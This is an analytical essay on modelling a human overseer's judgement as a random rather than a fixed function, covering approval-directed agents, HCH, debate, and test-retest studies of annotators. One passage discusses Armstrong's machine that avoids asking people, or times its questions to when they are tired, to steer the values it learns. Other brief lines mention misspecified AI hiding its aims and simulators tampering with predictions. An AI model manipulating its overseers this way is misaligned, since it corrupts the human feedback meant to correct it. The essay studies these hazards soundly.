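# Human Judgement as a Random Rather Than a Fixed Function of Its Input

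## Defining a person's judgement as a function of an input

Many designs in AI alignment, the field that tries to make artificial intelligence do what people want, treat human judgement as a function. The input is a question or a proposed action, and the output is an answer or a rating. A machine learns to predict the output and acts on its prediction, so nobody has to define good behaviour in advance. The person whose judgement it predicts is called the overseer, and the function that maps each proposed action to the overseer's rating is called the approval function.

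An ordinary function gives one output for each input. A person who hears the same question on Monday and again on Thursday may answer it differently, and if that happens even once, such a function can't describe that person's answers.

For many uses of human judgement, variation in a person's answers to the same input is only a nuisance. When a person labels photographs of cats, a wrong label is a mistake about the cat and can be checked against it. The problem is more serious when the person's judgement itself sets the machine's target. If that judgement changes from day to day, there may be nothing else to consult about which version the machine should aim at.

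### Two designs that consult a person

In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed an alternative to machines that pursue goals. In his proposal, an artificial agent called Arthur has a human overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates the expected rating Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Christiano calls this approval-directed behaviour.

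Christiano sketched how the procedure might work using a system that can assign probabilities to ordinary sentences. Arthur asks the system how good Hugh would rate action *a*, on a scale from 0 to 1, if he understood the current situation and had a few hours to decide. Arthur repeats this for every available action and compares the results. Hugh does not need to be present. In another version, Hugh occasionally rates an action, and Arthur updates its model of his ratings and acts on the model's predictions.

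A goal-directed chess program plays the moves that win, while an approval-directed one plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good and will lose games if Hugh is a weak player. Christiano accepted that the quality of the decisions would be limited by whichever of Hugh and Arthur was less able, but he hoped that failures would be milder. If Hugh were too apathetic to look at proposals properly, he would end up with a lackadaisical assistant, whereas a machine with a wrongly specified goal would work against its users and have a reason to hide it. The design also commits its builders to very little, since Hugh can approve changes to Arthur, including a change of overseer.

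Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, cite approval-directed agents as a similar conceptual target for their method of reinforcement learning (training by trial and numerical reward). Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the reward that follows from it, so an agent can discover multi-step tricks that no human understands. Their method credits each action only with its immediate reward plus the overseer's estimate of how useful it will prove. In state *s*, the agent picks the action *a* that maximises *r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*), where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's approval, which is a single number for a given *s* and *a*.

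Farquhar and colleagues tested imperfect approval by adding noise of varying strength to the approval values in a small grid world. Better approval made the good behaviour more consistent, but even under heavy noise they could choose a planning horizon at which the agent performed well. However, the noise represented an overseer who foresees consequences badly. This is a different defect from inconsistency, since an overseer who foresees consequences rather well might still give a different number tomorrow.

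The second design, HCH, depends even more on the person. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, whose title expands the recursive acronym, Christiano (posting as paulfchristiano, 2018) gives Hugh a machine that answers any question by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer it if he, too, had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. One commenter gives the example of a mathematical conjecture that Hugh sees he could prove given three lemmas. He asks for each lemma, the copy working on the first asks for smaller lemmas, and so on until some copy can answer unaided. Christiano thought this was the best way he had to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment". But "perfectly imitating" Hugh is well defined only if there is one definite answer he would give. Another commenter, Rafael Harth, points out that HCH is a family of schemes with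 two parameters, the human *h* and the time *t* that each copy has to think. Neither parameter specifies the occasion or *h*'s state that day.

### Deterministic and stochastic maps

Let *X* be the set of possible inputs and *Y* the set of possible outputs. A deterministic map *f*: *X* → *Y* gives exactly one output for each input. If *x* is the proposal "send the draft contract today" and *f*(*x*) = 0.7, then Hugh rates the proposal 0.7 every time he is asked.

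Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a survey of ways to build large pieces of reasoning out of small human tasks, writes *H*(*x*) for what a worker with 15 minutes returns when given task *x*. HCH is the limiting case in which workers can hand sub-tasks to an unlimited number of further workers. The survey suggests saving labour by storing *H*'s response to each input and reusing it whenever the input recurs. This loses nothing if *H* is deterministic, because a fresh answer would be identical to the stored one. But an actual worker may answer the same task differently a second time, and storing the response makes the first answer permanent.

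Ought recognises a closely related difficulty under the heading "Humans are not functional data structures". Nobody can save a person's state of mind and restart from it several times. Ought proposes using different workers and giving them written notes full enough to make their mental states roughly comparable. How closely those states must match depends on how much the answers change when the states differ.

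A stochastic map gives a probability distribution over outputs for each input. It is written *H*: *X* → Δ*Y*, where Δ*Y* is the set of all probability distributions over *Y*. If the possible outputs are "approve" and "reject", *H*(*x*) might give approval a probability of 0.8 and rejection 0.2, so that Hugh approves about eight times in ten when asked about *x*. A deterministic map is the special case in which each input gives a single output with probability 1. Writing *H* as a stochastic map therefore allows Hugh's judgement to vary without assuming that it does.

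Both fixed and random functions appear in the theory of AI debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a human judges. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) represent human judgement as an oracle, a black box that the participants can query. They begin with a deterministic oracle, which has one yes-or-no answer to each question, and then move to a stochastic one, which draws an independent random answer to every query. They say the oracle has to be stochastic for the model to fit most real situations. The judge can settle a dispute by checking the one contested step if the oracle is deterministic, but may have to ask the same question many times to estimate a probability if it is stochastic.

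The stochastic version has not become the standard one. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), including Brown-Cohen, go back to an oracle with a single value for each question. They worry about "fuzzy human judgments", and their protocol penalises a debater whose argument is too fragile, such as a claim that rests on 50 supporting papers out of 99, where one bad paper would overturn the conclusion. This guards against errors in individual pieces of evidence, but the oracle still returns the same bit every time it is given the same question.

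### Expectation, median, mode and majority

When a person's answer is a distribution, a designer can extract a single verdict from it in several standard ways. Suppose that Hugh, asked about action *a*, gives a rating of 0.2 with probability 0.4, a rating of 0.6 with probability 0.3, and a rating of 1.0 with probability 0.3.

The expectation, or mean, is the sum of the ratings weighted by their probabilities, which here is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.56. Hugh never gives a rating of 0.56. The median, 0.6, is the rating with at least half the probability at or below it and at least half at or above it. The mode, 0.2, is the most likely rating.

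A majority verdict is one with a probability above one half. No single rating in the example meets that threshold, so there is no majority rating. But if a rating of 0.5 or more counts as approval, Hugh approves with probability 0.6, so the majority verdict is to approve, even though the rating he gives most often is low.

Now add action *b*, which Hugh rates at 0.58 every time.

| Summary of Hugh's ratings | Action *a* | Action *b* | Arthur takes |
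|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 0.56 | 0.58 | *b* |
| Median | 0.6 | 0.58 | *a* |
| Mode | 0.2 | 0.58 | *b* |
| Majority (0.5 or more counts as approval) | approve | approve | either |

Hugh is the same man in every row, and Arthur knows everything about Hugh's ratings, but Arthur's actions still depend on the summary.

### Three things that look like uncertainty about Hugh

The expectation in Christiano's "expected rating" is over Arthur's uncertainty about Hugh's answer, so the phrase does not commit him to the top row. He used a scale from 0 to 1 to accommodate that uncertainty, as when Arthur doesn't know whether a bridge is sound but thinks Hugh does. If Arthur knew exactly what Hugh would say, Christiano wrote, approval-direction would amount to Arthur doing what Hugh instructs. This assumes that Hugh would give one definite answer, which Arthur merely doesn't know.

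Suppose Arthur's predictor puts a probability of 0.7 on Hugh's approving some action. At least three quite different situations could lie behind the number.

Hugh may be variable, approving on 70 askings out of 100 and rejecting on the other 30. This is within-person variation.

"Hugh" may instead be a job title, and the predictor may not know who will be on duty. If seven in ten of the people who might be on duty would always approve and the rest would always reject, each person's judgement is a deterministic function of the input, and the 0.7 probability of approval reflects between-person variation.

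Or Hugh may be a particular man with a settled answer that the predictor has not worked out, in which case the 0.7 describes only the predictor's ignorance.

More evidence affects the prediction differently in each case. If Hugh's answer is settled, asking him once moves the prediction to 0 or 1, where it stays. If the staff differ, finding out who is on duty and asking that person once does the same. If Hugh's own answer varies, 0.7 remains the correct prediction even after years of watching him.

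Asking the same person twice also helps show whether that person is consistent. If Hugh's judgement is settled, his two answers always match. If it varies and his answers are independent of each other, they match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Two people drawn at random from a large staff, each perfectly consistent, also match with probability 0.58, so we cannot tell from agreement between different people alone whether any of them is consistent.

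In a worked example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a researcher wants a review of the studies on caffeine and learning, and one debater gives a probability of 3/4 that a human would find a clear flaw in a particular study. To check this, the judge sends the question to a number of raters and sees whether the share who find the flaw is close enough to 3/4. Each rater could have a 3/4 chance of finding the flaw, or three-quarters of the raters could always find it and the rest never. The difference doesn't affect the protocol, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to know what one particular overseer thinks of the study.

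Researchers who work with labelled data have made similar but not identical distinctions. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) treats annotation, the labelling of examples for a machine to learn from, as a kind of measurement. It treats disagreement between annotators as a sign of uncertainty in the thing they are labelling, and relates their reliability and confidence to uncertainty in the measurement. Uncertainty from lack of knowledge is a separate category. However, the simple measures of reliability it lists include the average agreement between annotators, and on that measure a person who consistently holds a minority view can score as badly as one who answers at random. The subtitle of *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024), "Model Confidence or Human Label Variation?", gives two possible meanings of the predictor's 0.7.

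### What the phrase "what Hugh would say" names

If Hugh always gives the same answer to the same input, "what Hugh would say" refers to a single answer, and Arthur only has to find out what it is. If Hugh's answers vary, the designer has to decide what the phrase means. It could mean the whole distribution of his answers, its mean, the majority verdict, or the answer he would give under specified conditions. Even a perfect predictor would return only the distribution, so the designer would still have to decide what to do with it.

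Christiano's essay *implementing our considered judgment* takes the last of these routes. A person spends a few days on a question *Q* with the help of a black box *J*, which instantly answers any other question. The person's answers to all possible questions form a new and presumably better function, *R*[*J*]. If *R*[*J*] = *J*, further reflection changes nothing, and *J* reflects the person's considered judgement. Christiano notes that the outcome also depends on the person and the surroundings, so he stipulates that both stay fixed. It is always "the same two days unfolding over and over again", with only *Q* and *J* changing.

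Even then, the function may have to be random, because the theorem Christiano relies on guarantees only that some *randomised* function *J* satisfies the equation. If a contrarian always answers one yes-or-no question with the opposite of *J*'s output, no fixed output can match the contrarian's answer. A *J* that outputs yes half the time does match, because the contrarian then also answers yes half the time.

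For a less perverse person, freezing the two days does give every question a single answer, but it leaves open which two days to freeze. In the approval-directed proposal, Christiano suggested a few hours at a desk under completely normal conditions, which rules out many strange versions of Hugh but still leaves many ordinary ones. Hugh after a good night's sleep and Hugh after a bad one can each be a deterministic function and still disagree about the contract.

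## What counts as asking the same question twice

Suppose Hugh always approves the draft contract when he is rested and always rejects it when he is tired. A sceptic could fairly object that nothing random has happened. Hugh's condition is part of the input, so he received two different inputs, and an ordinary function can give a different output for each. On this view, people are deterministic, and their answers look variable only because whoever recorded the input left most of it out.

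### The hidden-state argument

The argument assumes that a physical process in the person produces each answer. That process depends on the question, *x*, and the person's condition on hearing it, including how they slept, what they were just thinking about, and ultimately the arrangement of every cell in the brain. This condition is the hidden state, *s*. The argument also assumes that the question and the full state together allow only one answer, so a deterministic function *f*(*x*, *s*) describes the person. When Hugh approved on Monday and refused on Thursday, *x* was the same but *s* had changed.

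Almost everyone accepts that answers depend on the state of a person's brain, but it is much less clear that this state allows only one answer. Single neurons respond slightly differently each time to the same stimulus, and some physical events may be fundamentally random. A determinist can reply that neural noise comes from smaller, unobserved details of the brain's state, such as the positions of molecules around a synapse. That may be right, but no experiment on people's answers could settle it, because nobody can return a brain to exactly the same state and ask again.

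A full brain state never recurs, so if it counts as part of the input, *f* never receives the same input twice and nobody can catch it giving two outputs for one input. The conclusion that *f* is fixed then holds trivially. We could explain a run of coin tosses in the same way, by counting the exact moment of each toss as part of the input. Determinism of this kind fits every possible record of answers, so it doesn't help anyone predict the next one. It also doesn't help a designer much, because Arthur can't read Hugh's whole brain before each decision. Even if he could, someone would still have to tell him which of Hugh's states to use when Hugh is asleep or away.

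The determinist is right, though, that how random a person looks depends partly on how much of the input the observer recorded.

### Playing the same noise twice

Psychophysics is the study of how sensation depends on physical stimuli. In a typical hearing experiment, a listener has to detect a faint tone in a burst of hiss. The hiss is random, so every trial differs physically even if the experimenter records them all the same way. Isabelle and Colburn (1995), in *Binaural detection with reproducible narrow-band maskers*, used a fixed set of 30 noise samples with five listeners. Each listener answered fairly consistently when a sample was repeated, and the answers depended strongly on which sample was played. An experimenter who recorded only the loudness and pitch of the noise would have attributed much of this variation to chance.

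Listeners sometimes answer differently even when the sound is identical. Researchers measure this with the double-pass method. They run a series of trials twice, with the same background hiss each time, and count how often the listener gives the same answer. The psychologist David Green drew attention to this kind of inconsistency in 1964. With two choices, people typically give the same answer on about three trials in four, compared with one in two if they pressed buttons at random.

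Turning that share into an amount of noise takes a model. The usual one assumes that each sound produces a single number in the listener, a sort of tone-likeness, and that the listener reports a tone when the number passes a threshold. The number is the sum of an external part, which comes from the hiss and is the same on both passes, and an internal part, which is new each time. Take the simplest case, with no tone present and the threshold in the middle. If both parts follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), with a standard deviation of 1 for the external part and σ for the internal part, the sums on the two passes have a correlation of 1/(1 + σ²), and the answers match with probability

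½ + arcsin(1/(1 + σ²))/π.

The two answers always match when σ = 0 and match two times in three when σ = 1. As σ grows further, the match rate falls towards one half. Solving the formula for σ gives its value from the match rate. In real experiments, the tone pushes both answers the same way, which raises the match rate. Researchers therefore estimate σ and the tone's strength together, from the shares of correct and matching answers.

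The internal part is substantial. *Noise power fluctuations and the masking of sine signals* describes another way to estimate it. A model listener that measures only the energy in each sound does better than real listeners. To bring it down to human performance, modellers usually have to add internal noise at least as large as the external noise, and sometimes several times larger.

"Internal noise", σ, covers everything that differs between the two passes, including a blink, a slip of the finger or a moment's inattention, and not only noise in the nerves. It measures how much the hidden state matters but doesn't identify what is in it. The amount of internal noise also varies with the stimulus. In *Reliability of Ratings in an Auditory Signal-Detection Experiment* (Nixon and Bell, 1971), four listeners rated the same 100 waveforms on ten occasions. Their ratings were more reliable for waveforms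 that contained a tone than for those that were only noise, a difference that a stochastic map can represent.

These experiments show that a person's answers can vary even when the input is recorded in full, down to the waveform. They don't show how often Hugh will contradict himself about a contract, since experimenters deliberately make the sounds hard to hear. Annotators who label the same items twice provide better evidence for judgements about text.

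### Choosing which states to average over

Hidden states and random answers fit into one formula:

P(*y*|*x*) = Σₛ P(*y*|*x*, *s*) *w*(*s*).

The left side is the probability that Hugh gives answer *y* to question *x*. The right side is the probability that he gives it in state *s*, averaged over states with weights *w*(*s*). If determinism is true and *s* is the full brain state, every P(*y*|*x*, *s*) is 0 or 1 and all the randomness comes from *w*. Otherwise, some randomness remains within each state. The formula holds either way, so a designer doesn't need to know whether determinism is true.

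The designer has to specify *w*, the reference distribution of states, because the probability that Hugh approves the contract depends on it. Suppose he approves with probability 0.9 when rested and 0.3 when tired. (These needn't be 0 or 1 even for a determinist, because "rested" and "tired" each cover many brain states.) His overall probability of approving is then 0.3 plus 0.6 times the weight on "rested" in *w*.

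| States the designer averages over | Weight on "rested" | Probability of approval | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only days after a good night's sleep | 1.0 | 0.90 | approve |
| Ordinary office hours | 0.7 | 0.72 | approve |
| The hours when contracts really arrive | 0.2 | 0.42 | reject |

The verdict flips when the weight on "rested" falls below one third, although nothing about Hugh or the contract changes between the rows. Defining a stochastic approval function therefore requires choosing how to weight the states. If nobody chooses the weights deliberately, they will be set by default by the data. A predictor trained on a log of Hugh's past decisions inherits whatever mixture of states he was in when he made them. If contracts tend to arrive on Friday evening, it will learn 0.42 and output that as his opinion.

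We can't put all the weight on Hugh at his best, because we can't tell from the numbers when that is. Rested Hugh may be thinking clearly, or he may be in a good mood and approving things without much scrutiny, while tired Hugh worries about the penalty clause. Christiano also chooses *w* when he specifies a few hours at a desk.

Anything that can alter Hugh's state can also alter his verdict. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, considers a machine that learns its values by asking people questions, and notes that it could time a question for when the respondents were especially tired or alert. In his main example, the machine gives equal credence to two theories of value, one on which only cakes are good and one on which only deaths are good. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It has worked out that people will say cake is right if it asks, so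 asking leads to one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it still gives each theory half its credence, and causing three deaths has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it doesn't ask. A machine that could influence the respondents' state through timing could instead wait to ask until they were likely to give the answer that suited it.

Armstrong proposes a rule he calls "conservation of expected ethics", which forbids any action that changes the credence the machine expects to have later in any theory of value. He shows that the rule must also hold conditional on every fact, or the machine can still gain by avoiding mixed messages such as "the right option is the harder one". A machine that treats Hugh's next answer as final breaks the rule, because it can make its expected probability of approval 0.9 or 0.3 by choosing when to ask. If its target is Hugh's verdict under a fixed *w*, an answer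 from tired Hugh is only evidence about that target, and a machine that weighs evidence correctly can't expect to shift its own opinion by choosing when to ask. The machine must also be unable to influence the weighting, which rules out using "Hugh's states over the coming year" if the machine can disrupt his sleep during that year.

Christiano's Arthur has less reason to try this than Armstrong's machine does, because Arthur would keep Hugh up late only if he expected Hugh to rate that action highly.

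### Memory, resets and long sittings

Even with *w* settled, asking Hugh repeatedly is an unreliable way to estimate his probability of approval, because the first asking changes him. He may remember that he approved and say so again, for consistency or to save effort, in which case his answers agree more often than fresh judgements would. Or he may think more about the penalty clause, learn something and refuse the second time. Some psychologists hold that people construct their preferences when asked. If so, the first question may even have created the view that he reports the second time.

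Psychophysicists largely avoid this problem because nobody remembers a particular burst of hiss. They can play 50 trials and then repeat them in a new order without the listener noticing. Hugh will notice that he has seen the contract before. A longer gap lets his memory fade but also gives him more time to change his mind, and we can't separate the two effects using a single match rate.

Resetting a copy of Hugh would remove the memory. *Modeling AI control with humans*, another of Christiano's essays, uses an imaginary simulation of a person that an operator can stop, save and restart from any saved point. If the simulation is deterministic, restarting it from one snapshot with the same question gives the same answer every time. The answers match because the operator has held *s* fixed, so they wouldn't show that Hugh is consistent. If the simulation includes some randomness, the restarts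 sample P(*y*|*x*, *s*) for that one moment of Hugh's life. To get P(*y*|*x*), the operator would need snapshots from many days, mixed in the proportions given by *w*, so resetting leaves the weighting problem unsolved.

Real answers that Hugh gives in one sitting have a similar defect, even if he forgets each one immediately, because he is rested or tired throughout. If the two states are equally likely, he approves with probability 0.6 overall, and two answers from unrelated days match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Two answers from the same sitting match with probability 0.82 if he is rested and 0.58 if he is tired, which averages 0.70. Asking more times in the same sitting doesn't help much, because the share of approvals in a hundred answers will be near 0.9 if he is rested or 0.3 if he is tired, and almost never near 0.6. The standard deviation of that share is about 0.30, compared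 with 0.05 for a hundred answers each given on a separate day.

The shared state also links his answers to different questions. Suppose an invoice has the same chances of approval as the contract, 0.9 with rested Hugh and 0.3 with tired Hugh. In one sitting he approves both with probability 0.45, whereas independent answers would give 0.36. A random function, meaning a probability distribution over whole deterministic maps, captures this correlation, whereas a stochastic map records only the 0.6 for each document. The hidden-state argument leads to a random function because each full state of Hugh fixes his answer to every question he might hear, so drawing a state draws an entire map. The stochastic oracle of Brown-Cohen and colleagues draws every answer independently, so it suits a judge who sends each query to a new rater better than one who puts them all to Hugh in one sitting.

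### A person as the simplest model of their behaviour

Perhaps a designer could avoid all this questioning by defining Hugh as a mathematical object. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to specify an AI's goal this way. The AI would pursue whatever a particular human would settle on with the help of an unlimited computer. He didn't think this solved the problem of controlling AI, but he believed it was the first precise goal that wasn't obviously terrible. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's book, explains that researchers would collect high-resolution data about a real person and define the virtual one as the simplest system that matches it. In *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano describes this as "the simplest model consistent with the observed input/output behavior". In the usual formal sense, the simplest model is the shortest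 computer program that reproduces that behavior.

If Hugh approves a contract and later rejects the same one, no deterministic function of the contract alone is consistent with the record of his answers. A longer program can be, if it includes a list of what he answered each time. For a thousand yes-or-no answers with no pattern except that 60% are approvals, the list takes about 970 bits. The program then reproduces all thousand answers but provides no basis for predicting the next one, because the list covers only past answers.

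The obvious fix is to let the model give probabilities, and to add to its length a penalty for each answer it predicted poorly. The best short model of those thousand answers then gives approval a probability of 0.6. The total is still about 970 bits, but the model now makes a sensible prediction for the next question. It is also a stochastic map, so the designer still has to choose a summary.

Richer data would bring the hidden state back into the model. In *formalizing value extrapolation*, a 2012 discussion of the proposal, one commenter describes the human's definition as a brute-force search for a model that explains brain-imaging data. If the scans showed when Hugh was tired, the model could replace 0.6 with 0.9 or 0.3 as appropriate, saving nearly 300 bits per thousand answers. The search would therefore favour a model that included Hugh's tiredness, as long as the extra code took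 fewer bits than it saved. Someone would still have to choose the virtual Hugh's starting state.

The starting state could matter a great deal, because the virtual human then deliberates for a very long time. Another commenter in the same discussion objects that the process might be chaotic, with early decisions about the person's surroundings shaping all the later ones, but allows that the result might still be good enough. The set-up would also put the person in a very unusual state of mind. Christiano concedes that his views on the moral importance of hypothetical people would change if he found himself in a plainly hypothetical situation.

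He is less worried that a slightly wrong model of a mind would go badly wrong, because it would soon make bad predictions and observers could discard it. *What is paul-boxing?* argues that this makes a person easier to specify. Observers can quickly discard a model that outputs gibberish, but they would take much longer to discard one that has Hugh approving half the time when the true rate is 60%, because no single answer contradicts either figure. Telling the two rates apart with reasonable confidence takes a hundred or more independent answers, and Hugh's repeated answers would not be independent because he remembers the contract.

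In *Hazards for formal specifications*, Christiano (2011) had already described a deeper difficulty with simplicity, warning that if the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of a person's behaviour may consist essentially of that description. This takes the hidden-state argument to its limit. The shortest complete explanation of why Hugh refused on Thursday might be the laws of physics, the initial conditions and directions for finding Hugh. That explanation would account for every variation in his answers without isolating anything about Hugh himself. It would also be unclear how to put a new question to such a model, since a universe that runs by itself takes no inputs.

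The same essay raises the possibility that a more powerful agent is simulating the person and could control their answers by controlling their surroundings. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes a related worry about a theoretical prediction method that considers all possible programs and gives more weight to short ones. If simulating some universe is the simplest way to predict a human, inhabitants of that universe who wanted to influence us would have a reason to tamper with the simulation. The scenario is speculative and assumes a predictor with far more computing power than any real one. But tampering would be harder to detect if Hugh's answers vary. When his past answers are split almost evenly, a program could nudge his next answer either way without contradicting anything he has said.

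Christiano came to think that the boxed human was mostly superseded and had never really been necessary. He preferred to instruct an AI indirectly, by telling it to do whatever people want and having it ask them when the time comes.

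## How often the same person gives a different answer

An AI that asks a person what they want when a decision has to be made will get one answer. How much the AI should rely on that answer depends on how likely the person was to give a different one. Researchers estimate this by asking the same person the same question twice. The share of questions that get the same answer both times is called test-retest agreement. It ranges from about 60% for weak preferences between two chatbot responses to nearly 100% for easy choices between two patients.

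### Labelling text twice

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, paid people recruited online to label short English texts, then had them label the same texts again two weeks later. The four tasks had 50 items each. People judged whether a text was offensive; whether its sentiment was positive, negative or objective; whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither (entailment); and whether a phrase referred to anything (anaphora). Thirty people started, and sixteen finished both rounds of all four tasks.

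| Task | Number of labels | Same label both times | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 2 | 74.4% | 0.27 |
| Sentiment | 3 | 69.2% | 0.17 |
| Entailment | 3 | 72.6% | 0.28 |
| Anaphora | 2 | 80.5% | 0.22 |
| All four | | 74.2% | 0.23 |

People changed about one label in four. The researchers had picked items on which earlier annotators disagreed a lot, so the rate on ordinary text is probably lower. Surprisingly, people were slightly less consistent in judging entailment than offensiveness, even though entailment seems more a matter of logic than of taste.

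The overall figure is very close to one from an earlier experiment on hate speech. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) tested whether time and language affect a person's labels. Consistency was low throughout, with a mean agreement of 74.5%, but they didn't find that it was lower when the language changed between English and German. They had expected it to be, because psychologists have found that offensive phrases seem weaker to people in their second language. The two results aren't fully independent, because both teams used the same recruitment platform and a similar time gap.

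Few researchers check whether annotators give the same answer twice. For the 2025 paper, Abercrombie and colleagues also searched the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main collection of research on language processing by computer. Of more than 80,000 papers, 56 reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. Many of the others involve no labelling, so that ratio overstates the neglect, but more than half of the 56 were about machine translation. Fifteen didn't give enough detail to work out how much time passed between the two rounds of labelling. Most of the rest repeated items within one sitting, when annotators may remember their first answers.

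People seem to match their earlier answers less well as the gap between rounds grows. Among the 56, Xuansong Li and colleagues (2010) found this with gaps of a week, two weeks and a month on a task of matching words between languages, and Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) found it with gaps from a few minutes to a few days on ratings of sentiment.

### Agreement that chance would produce anyway

The most consistent of the sixteen annotators gave the same label both times on 81.5% of posts. An annotator who paid no attention and marked a random 90% of posts as inoffensive, then did the same again two weeks later, would match on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%.

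Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *A* is the observed agreement and *C* is the agreement we would expect if the two rounds were unrelated but each label kept its overall frequency, then

κ = (*A* − *C*)/(1 − *C*).

The inattentive annotator has *A* = *C* = 0.82, so κ = 0. Someone who never changes a label has κ = 1. The overall κ in the table is 0.23, so the annotators were less than a quarter of the way from chance to perfect consistency. Their agreement was 74.2%, and for κ to be this low, *C* must have been about two thirds, as happens when one label is much more common than the others.

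The chance-corrected figure is not obviously better than plain percent agreement. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, report plain percentages for their main results because they argue that a realistic correction for chance requires a model of the randomness in people's decisions, so the corrected figure no longer purely describes what people did. The choice also depends on the purpose. If Arthur has Hugh's logged verdict on the contract and wants to know whether Hugh would repeat it, percent agreement is the right measure. If the worry is that Hugh approves 95% of everything without reading it, κ is more useful, because it would be near zero in that case while percent agreement would still be high.

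### From matching answers to a usual answer

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest of the kind of judgement that companies use to train chatbots. Participants supplied their own past ChatGPT queries and a profile of personal facts. For each query, they saw two responses from the same AI model, one written with access to the profile and one without. They rated their preference on a five-point scale, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

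They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). They did so in 34 of 46 comparisons (73.9%) when their first preference was "much better", and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) when it was "slightly better". These counts treat a move to "about the same" as a change, but not a move between "much better" and "slightly better" for the same response.

Suppose there are two possible answers, and on each occasion a person gives their usual one with probability *p*, independently of what they said before. Hugh, with *p* = 0.7, matched himself with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. In general,

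*A* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)², and therefore *p* = ½(1 + √(2*A* − 1)).

An agreement of 68% gives √0.36 = 0.6 and *p* = 0.80. An agreement of 75%, close to the figure for labelling text, gives *p* ≈ 0.85. People who reverse nearly a third of their choices therefore give an unusual answer only one time in five. The reversal rate is higher because an unusual answer on either occasion can cause a mismatch.

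For the chatbot comparisons this is only approximate, since "about the same" was a third option.

Seventy-five comparisons from ten people are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 77%, and even that overstates the precision because it treats the comparisons as independent. Strong preferences plausibly last better than weak ones, but a 15-point gap between groups of 46 and 29 could easily arise by chance. So could 17 matches among the 29 weak preferences, even if people were answering at random. The researchers nevertheless relied on the difference when they chose to test their model only on strong preferences, which left 291 of the 821 judgements they had kept from 87 participants.

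### Similar prompts and identical ones

In much larger collections of ratings, the same person rarely rates the same item twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for near-repeats in two of them. In PRISM people scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms they scored how harmful a prompt was, from 0 to 100. The researchers used software to find pairs of similar items rated by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by 15 points or more. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs, so people with many pairs must have supplied most of the consistent ones.

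These are not test-retest rates. Most of the pairs are similar rather than identical, and in PluriHarms nobody rated the same prompt twice. The 673 PluriHarms comparisons come from just seven pairs of prompts, and in four of the seven the researchers themselves thought one prompt was more harmful than the other, so different scores may be correct. (Their breakdown of those four is hard to use. It puts about 286 comparisons more than 15 points apart, which is already more than the 240 they count in the whole dataset.)

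The other three pairs had the same meaning in different words. In 29% of 281 comparisons, the two scores differed by more than 15 points, and in 17% they differed by more than 30. One person gave the maximum harm score to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and a zero to a reworded version of it. These differences show sensitivity to wording, which a fixed function can also have, so they don't show that a person would score the same wording differently on another day.

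PRISM contains some exact repeats. In the most striking example, one person rated a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues analyse 44 cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical, with scores 15 to 90 points apart and 35 apart on average. But the researchers drew all 44 from pairs they had already found to differ by at least 15 points. The cases show that a person's ratings of the same response can differ by up to 90 points. To learn how often such inconsistency occurs, we would need to know how many identical pairs got similar scores.

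When the researchers removed the PluriHarms annotators who were often inconsistent, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators had also given harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the other half, and the researchers conclude that inconsistent annotators tend to be more lenient.

Severe scoring and chance could explain at least part of this. Someone who scores nearly every prompt above 90 has little room to give the same prompt two scores 15 points apart, so severe raters will look consistent whether or not they are paying attention. Removing annotators at random would also flip some close majorities. The 18.6% therefore measures how much the verdicts depend on who is in the pool, and only an unknown part of it comes from unstable answers. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators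 this way would produce a better-trained model.

### Moral judgements

In a sacrificial dilemma, someone can cause one death to prevent several others. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six such dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart, changing the characters' names to make the stories harder to recognise. People answered whether the character should cause the death, on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" in the middle.

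Almost half of the ratings (49%) changed. Many of the changes were small, but 14% of all ratings switched between "should" and "should not", by an average of 3.6 points, more than half the width of the scale. Another 11% changed to or from "neither". Ignoring strength, then, people gave a different verdict about a quarter of the time, about as often as they did when labelling text.

The reversal rate ranged from 8% for a dilemma about organ transplants to 20% for one involving gas. Reversals were spread widely across people, with over half reversing at least one of their six verdicts and only about one in twenty reversing three or more.

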